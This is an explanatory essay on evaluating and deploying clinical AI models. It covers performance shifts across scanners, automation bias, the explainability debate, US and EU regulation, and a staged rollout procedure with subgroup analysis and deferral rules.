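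The women, the scanners and the year all differed between the two sets of images, so the London trial alone can't show what caused the shift. In the older set, among women screened on one manufacturer's machines, the model flagged 10.9% on a newer scanner and 6.3% on an older one, which suggests the scanner may have contributed. Differences in how machines acquire and process images could also make a model less effective, so *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) checked British machines for them.

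In Switzerland, the same kind of shift led to too few alarms, which is more dangerous than too many and harder to notice. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial model on 22,673 stored mammograms from three makes of scanner. With one threshold for all three, the model flagged 23.5% of images from Siemens machines, 22.7% from GE machines and 5.0% from Philips machines. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, compared with 4 of 82 on the others.

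A radiologist who saw a low score on a Philips image would have had no reason to suspect the scanner. A heat map would probably not have helped, because the scanner affects the whole image.

An executive at the manufacturer said the model had been trained mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Each Swiss site used one make of machine at a time, so different makes were used on different groups of women. Philips images still scored about 10 points lower after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences.

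With separate thresholds, the model found 25 of the 33 cancers on Philips images instead of 21, and flagged fewer women overall. But it still missed eight, even though the researchers had chosen the thresholds on the same images they used for testing, which tends to make results look better. They suggest that a screening programme may have to stop using the model on some scanners. The model seems to have ranked the Philips images less well, as the COVID-19 models did with images at outside hospitals, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

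These shifts show up in the share of patients a model flags, which a hospital can calculate every week. Accuracy takes much longer to measure. The London trial found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, and a cancer that everyone missed may not be found until the next screening, three years later. But the share flagged varied a lot from week to week in London, so a small shift could go unnoticed for some time.

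### A realistic test of skin diagnosis

In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, Anriot, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared three models with 652 physicians on 1,117 skin lesions, including rare and atypical ones. Each case included photographs and the patient's history. The study was a test on realistic data, not a deployment, although headlines called it a real-world study. The physicians answered standardised cases on a test platform without help from the models, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

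Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) gives these figures for choosing among nine diagnostic categories:

| | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, a recent model, using one kind of image | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, also using clinical photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
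| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than one year's experience | 59.1% |
| An older neural network | 56.7% |

Extra information made PanDerm less accurate. The researchers attribute this partly to the clinical photographs, which were more complex than those it had trained on. This is another example of a model doing worse when its inputs change.

On the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant, the image-only model had a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%. Physicians had a balanced accuracy of only 0.65, but they caught more of the cancers while raising many more false alarms. That may be the better balance for a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, since a missed melanoma can be fatal.

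The test deliberately included difficult lesions, so its accuracy figures may not match those in an ordinary clinic. It also included few patients with darker skin, so it provides little evidence about accuracy gaps between skin tones.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The studies so far measured models, not the people who use them. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how experts handle wrong scores in real decisions. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that scores each report from 1 to 20 by the risk of later harm, such as a child's removal from home. If the score for removal is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

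The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs, often by entering zero where a family had a record. Many scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did. It would be unethical to run this as an experiment, because workers would have to be given false scores about children in danger.

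Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the software marked as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. The difference was clearer when scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Of the reports they investigated, more than half of the underestimated ones led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the others.

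After the model was introduced, the workers investigated more high-risk reports and fewer low-risk ones, so they had not simply ignored it. The overall share investigated stayed at about 45%. But investigating more of the reports whose risk was underestimated doesn't show that they recognised those scores as wrong. A worker who judged each report mainly on its own facts would do the same, because those families really were at higher risk. The result for the children is the same either way, but a worker who judged this way would also override many correct scores.

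De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the outcome largely to the information the workers had. They heard the call and could look up the family's records in the county's system, where the values were correct. They had also learned to do the job before the model existed. A radiologist looking at the same X-ray as the model has less independent information, and new staff who have always had a score may be less able to work without one.

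The software showed no explanation and none of its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have led workers to discover the fault, since a zero next to a family with a long history would have looked odd. But it might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records, and they would then have missed more children at risk.

The records are also incomplete, because the county learned whether a family needed services only if someone investigated. Suppose workers investigate 60 of 100 underestimated reports and find 30 families in need. They found 88% of the families in need if four of the other 40 also needed help, but only 60% if 20 did, and the records would be the same in both cases.

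De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the model had significantly widened or narrowed racial differences in who was investigated. The investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children. Because of the same gap in the records, these rates can't show whether decisions became more accurate for either group.

### Who opens the explanation

Many products could record whether a clinician opens an explanation and what the clinician does next. These logs would show whether clinicians use explanations when they are busy, which an experiment can't show if it puts an explanation on every screen. The logs would be a poor guide to whether explanations help, because clinicians choose when to look at them.

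Suppose doctors open the explanation for 200 of 1,000 predictions, mostly in difficult cases, and are right in 70% of those 200 and 90% of the rest. The explanations may have helped despite the lower accuracy, because without them the doctors might have been right in only 60% of the 200. Comparing accuracy with and without explanations can instead overstate their benefit if careful doctors open more of them and would have made better decisions regardless.

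A hospital could solve this by making the explanation available for a random half of patients, then comparing accuracy across all the cases in each half, whether or not anyone opened the explanation. In the example, accuracy would be 86% with the explanation available and 84% without it. Detecting this difference would take about 5,000 patients in each half. That is far more than any of the experiments with clinicians described above included, but it is feasible for a model that scores every patient in a large hospital.

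### How many hospitals check

Faults like these come to light only if someone looks for them. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report national survey figures for the US. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models built into their health records, and these hospitals reported the following checks:

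| | At least a few models | Most or all models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after deployment | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals that checked most or all of their models had risen from 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias a year earlier. Most of the remaining hospitals said they didn't know whether they checked (15% of all hospitals for accuracy and 21% for bias), although the survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology.

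These figures probably make hospitals' checking look better than it is. About half of the hospitals invited did not respond, and those that did were describing their own work. A hospital that once compared error rates for men and women could give the same answer as one that tests every group each month. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local checks, and they also have fewer patients to run them on.

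Manufacturers seldom supply the missing information. The FDA had authorised 1,247 AI devices by May 2025. The review that Bissoto and colleagues cite found that few devices had information on race or age, and fewer than 1% had socioeconomic information. The share with results reported by group may be even lower, since a manufacturer can list the ages of its test patients without giving the model's accuracy at each age.

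Hospitals that use the same model but are too small to measure its accuracy by group could combine their error counts for each group. In the four-system sepsis study, each site ran the same analysis on its own records and shared only the results, so no patient data left the hospital. Small hospitals could do the same, provided they compare thresholds and equipment before treating their patients as one population.

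## Deciding whether to deploy a model more widely

Suppose a hospital group has used the pneumonia model in one emergency department and wants to extend it to its clinics and to smaller hospitals nearby. Its managers have to decide what evidence to require before doing so. Researchers disagree about whether that evidence should include an explanation of how the model reaches its predictions.

### Should hospitals insist on explanations?

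Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should use models they can understand directly wherever mistakes could seriously harm people. Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one, because the simpler model can't match the original everywhere; if it did, nobody would need the original. Even a simpler model that makes the same predictions may base them on different information. For example, a model might predict reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in US data. A simpler model could reproduce most of its predictions using race, and a defendant who read that explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model had used race.

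Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, performance varied by at most 1% between methods on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by studying its results to find and correct problems in the data.

Another example is COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs, but Rudin reports that three if-then rules based on age and past crimes are just as accurate. Simpler models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a model with 130 inputs has a 73% chance of at least one wrong entry (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 2% for a model with two inputs.

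*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends always trying to build a readable model as accurate as the unreadable one, and adds that most people who use machine learning never try. This advice is most convincing for tables of meaningful measurements, such as the pneumonia records on which Caruana and colleagues' readable model slightly outperformed random forests. It is less convincing for X-rays. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images and that readability is harder to define for images, but expects developers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy.

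A hospital can choose a readable product only if someone sells one, and Babic and colleagues note in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had allowed onto the market used unreadable models. A rule requiring explanations would therefore mean adding them to such models afterwards, which Babic and colleagues oppose. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they warn of "ersatz understanding", in which people wrongly believe they understand the model better.

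In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue that current explanations give false assurance about individual patients, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. The later experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports their argument, since clinicians followed biased predictions even when heat maps highlighted bones instead of lungs.

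In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit these criticisms and defend explanations. The best evidence for their position is that explanations can reveal faults that ordinary validation misses, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia project. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit might also have revealed that fault, but only after asthma patients had been harmed.

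Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. For example, a heat map that helps a radiologist check an X-ray may not help the patient decide whether to accept a treatment.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate two uses of explanations. The disappointing experiments mostly tested explanations that clinicians saw while deciding about one patient. The successes came from investigators who studied a model's general behaviour and then tested their suspicions. A hospital can therefore require that auditors get access to the model without requiring a heat map for every X-ray. If it required only the heat map, a manufacturer could supply one that looked plausible but didn't reflect how the model made its prediction.

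A hospital choosing between a readable model and a more accurate unreadable one should compare how well its doctors perform with each. Suppose the readable model is right for 78% of patients and the unreadable one for 80%. If doctors are right for 79% of patients when they use the unreadable model, but 81% when they use the readable one because they can spot its mistakes, the less accurate model is better for patients.

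### What US and EU rules require

US law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January, explains how it interprets the four conditions for this exemption:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
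- It supports a clinician's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It enables the clinician to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the clinician need not rely primarily on the software.

The pneumonia model fails the first condition because it analyses X-rays, so it is a medical device whatever explanation it displays. A model that estimates long-term heart risk from blood pressure and smoking could qualify for the exemption.

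To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software. Clinicians should be able to tell whether the data represent their own patients, and whether performance is untested or highly variable in some groups. The software should also point out missing or unexpected inputs. These recommendations are not binding and don't include a heat map or a full account of the computation.

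The FDA does not consider the fourth condition met when a decision is urgent, because clinicians have too little time to review the recommendation and are more likely to rely on it too much. If the heart model predicted an event within the next 24 hours, it would be a device. The National Law Review notes that many healthcare settings could count as time-critical.

Under the fourth condition, software can be exempt from a regulator's review partly because clinicians can review its recommendations themselves. The experiments with experts give reason for caution, since clinicians often followed wrong advice even when they could examine the X-ray. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the FDA's January changes allow more products onto the market without its prior review. Hospitals that buy these products will depend more on their own tests.

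The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and what could affect it. The instructions must also give its performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and describe its ability to explain its output "where applicable". Article 13 therefore doesn't clearly require an explanation of each prediction, and a manufacturer might argue that figures by group are not appropriate for its product.

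The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires manufacturers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Manufacturers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on manufacturers doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of this bias. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, for example, doctors' accuracy was affected by the position of a button, a design choice that a warning about bias would not have changed.

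Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, a year later than planned. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as some decisions about credit and public benefits, the date is now 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by these dates generally must comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission must decide by August 2027 where other product laws offer enough protection to replace parts of the requirements.

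The same regulation already makes testing by group easier, though it does not oblige hospitals to test. It lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards.

The main US rule on bias in patient-care tools, which AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces, bars healthcare providers that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of such tools. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule has applied in full since May 2025. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) does not prescribe how providers should identify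 the risk.

The duty to identify risky tools may not cover a model whose only input is an X-ray, even though neural networks can infer race and sex from the image. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model. A hospital that checked only its models' inputs could therefore miss the accuracy gaps in chest X-ray models described above.

In October 2025 a court struck down the gender identity provisions of the regulation that contains the rule on patient-care tools, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for unintended racial disparities under a separate civil rights law, Title VI. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, points out that this change is limited to Title VI. The change leaves the rule in place but makes it less clear how officials would treat a hospital whose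 model is unintentionally less accurate for one racial group.

Hospitals may also get less information from software suppliers. In December 2025, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing "model card" requirements from the US certification programme for health-record software. Model cards describe how a model works and how its developer tested it. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency said the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful. A governance committee could use them to decide which patient groups to test the model on first, even if they do little to help a doctor treating a patient.

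### A staged procedure

A hospital can do more than the law requires by extending a model's use in stages. The stages below follow an order similar to the one in *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?*, but add separate tests for each group and an audit.

1. **Silent trial.** The hospital runs the model on current patients without showing anyone the predictions. It checks whether inputs arrive correctly and whether the share of patients flagged is close to what it expected. Because doctors don't see the predictions, their diagnoses also provide a baseline for their unaided accuracy.
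2. **Local validation by group.** The hospital compares the silent predictions with confirmed diagnoses, separately for each group and each type of equipment. It should set its minimum standards before it sees the results, because it will otherwise be tempted to accept whatever the model achieves. If a group is too small, the hospital can extend the trial or combine error counts with other hospitals.
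3. **Audit for shortcuts.** Investigators look through explanations and errors for suspicious features, such as the emergency department's marker. They then change each feature and run the model again.
4. **Limited release.** One department shows the predictions for a random half of its patients. The hospital compares doctors' accuracy in the two halves, and records how often they follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong.
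5. **Monitoring.** The hospital tracks the share of patients flagged every week, by group and scanner, and measures accuracy as confirmed diagnoses arrive. A new scanner or software version sends the model back to the silent trial.

The hospital can find many faults in the first three stages, which expose no patient to the model's mistakes. It still needs the fourth stage because doctors may use equally good advice better for some groups of patients than for others, as generalists did in the study by Groh and colleagues.

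What the hospital should do depends on the fault it finds:

| Finding | Response | Caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model ranks patients well but flags too many or too few | Change the threshold | Check the new threshold on different patients |
| It ranks patients poorly on images from one make of scanner | Restrict it to other scanners | A new threshold cannot fix poor ranking |
| It is often confidently wrong about a recognisable type of case | Defer those cases to doctors | Deferring only low-confidence cases would miss these errors |
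| It relies on a marker | Retrain it on images without the marker | It may learn another shortcut, so test it at an outside hospital |
| It learned the wrong target, such as cost instead of illness | Retrain it on a better target | More data with the same labels will not help |
| It is accurate, but doctors make worse decisions with it | Redesign the display or stop | Repeat the limited release after any redesign |
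| Serious errors rise and nobody can find the cause | Stop | Continue the silent trial to look for the cause |

A hospital may be able to change a threshold within days, if the manufacturer and regulator permit it, but retraining usually depends on the manufacturer and can take months. In the meantime the hospital has to restrict the model or stop using it.

### One model, three groups

Suppose the limited release produces these figures for three groups of patients. Group A makes up 70% of patients, B 20% and C 10%.

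| | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 70% | 82% | +12 |
| Group B | 66% | 70% | +4 |
| Group C | 66% | 61% | −5 |
| All patients | 68.8% | 77.5% | +8.7 |

The overall result is excellent, but doctors make five more mistakes per 100 patients in group C. Accuracy improves for group B, although its gap with group A grows from 4 points to 12.

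The hospital would notice the benefit to A long before the harm to C. To have an 80% chance of detecting each change, it would need about 200 patients from A in each half of the trial, but about 1,450 from C. Since C makes up a tenth of patients, each half would have to include about 14,500 patients in total. With only 4,000 in each half, the estimate for C would have a margin of error of about seven points, so a measured fall of five points would not be statistically significant.

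Extending the model to C on that basis would be a mistake. A result of −5 with a margin of 7 is compatible with a small benefit, but harm is more likely. The hospital could instead require evidence that the model doesn't make decisions much worse in a group before using it there. This protects small groups from harm but also delays any benefit to them, because they take longest to test.

These are the main choices:

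| Who gets the model | A | B | C | All patients | Gap between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 70% | 66% | 66% | 68.8% | 4 |
| Everyone | 82% | 70% | 61% | 77.5% | 12 |
| A and B | 82% | 70% | 66% | 78.0% | 12 |
| B only | 70% | 70% | 66% | 69.6% | 0 |

Withholding the model from group A would close A's gap with B, but doctors would make 12 more mistakes per 100 patients in A than with the model, and nobody in B would be better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. It is persuasive when one patient's diagnosis doesn't affect another's care, but weaker when patients compete for something scarce. If the hospital has a fixed number of scan appointments, finding more disease in A could push patients in B down the queue, and B could end up worse off even though its diagnoses are more accurate.

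The wider gap is also a reason to improve the model for group B. The manufacturer may see little need to, because the model already raises overall accuracy by almost nine points. The hospital could use the model for both groups but renew the contract only if results for B improve.

**Group B.** Withholding the model from B would lower accuracy for B by four points and widen the gap with A to 16 points. Before deciding, the hospital should check which kinds of mistakes changed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in B have pneumonia. Without the model, doctors detect 80 of them and correctly clear 580 of the other 900. With it, they detect 60 and correctly clear 640. Accuracy rises from 66% to 70%, but missed cases double from 20 to 40. If a missed case does much more harm than a false alarm, the model harms B too.

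On these figures, withholding the model from group C is better than using it for everyone. It prevents five mistakes per 100 patients in group C and leaves groups A and B unaffected, so the average error rate also falls. It is harder to decide whether the hospital should select patients by group.

### Should the model be used only for some groups?

The argument for group-specific use is that doctors shouldn't use a tool on patients it harms. Some medical tools already have age limits. AZchest's label, for example, covers only adults, and nobody expects a hospital to use it on children for the sake of equal treatment.

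Race raises more difficulties than age. Hospital records of race are often missing or wrong, and some patients belong to more than one category. Patients in C also differ from one another, so the model may help some of them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raised similar objections to setting separate thresholds for each group. Patients who learned that the hospital had switched off a new tool because of their race might also lose confidence in their care, even if the decision protected them.

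The legal position in the US is also uncertain. The rule on patient-care tools bans discrimination by race, so a hospital that withheld a model from one racial group would need a strong justification. But it could also face a complaint if it kept using a model that it knew harmed that group. The hospital would need legal advice, and should look for a solution that doesn't depend on race.

Often a group does worse with the model because of something the hospital can act on directly. Suppose half the patients in C have portable X-rays. The model raises doctors' accuracy in C from 68% to 70% on images from the fixed machine but lowers it from 64% to 52% on portable images. These figures average to the 66% (without the model) and 61% (with it) above. If the hospital turned the model off only for portable images, accuracy in C would be 67%, a point higher than if it withheld the model from the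 whole group. This would also protect patients in A and B if the model handles their portable images badly.

The hospital should look for such a cause before it excludes anyone by race or sex. If it finds none and the harm persists, it could stop using the model for everyone. That would avoid unequal treatment, but group A would lose 12 points and group B four. Using the model for everyone would avoid having to select patients, but it would continue to harm group C. Using it only for the groups it helps may then be the least harmful choice, if that is lawful and the hospital keeps looking for the cause.

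### How to defer cases

Turning the model off for portable images is a form of deferral. A deferral rule can use any information available to the software before it shows a prediction, such as the type of image, a missing input or a close resemblance to images the model has often got wrong. The hospital should defer a type of case to doctors if they do better on it without the model. The model's accuracy alone isn't enough to decide this, because doctors may do even worse on the same cases without it.

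For a deferred X-ray, the screen should also state that the model did not assess the image. If the software showed no marks and no such message, a radiologist might assume that the model had found nothing. The FDA calls it an error of omission when someone fails to act because the software didn't prompt them.

Deferred cases also take up doctors' time. A department that reads 1,000 X-rays a week and defers 150 needs enough radiologists to read those 150 without the model's help. Radiologists may also get worse at reading without it as they get used to it, so the 66% that doctors achieved in C before the release may not last. The hospital can measure any decline by occasionally hiding the model's output on ordinary cases where its benefit is small.

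Meanwhile, the hospital can keep running the model on deferred cases without showing clinicians its predictions. If a new version meets the standard on these cases, the hospital can start a separate limited release for those patients.
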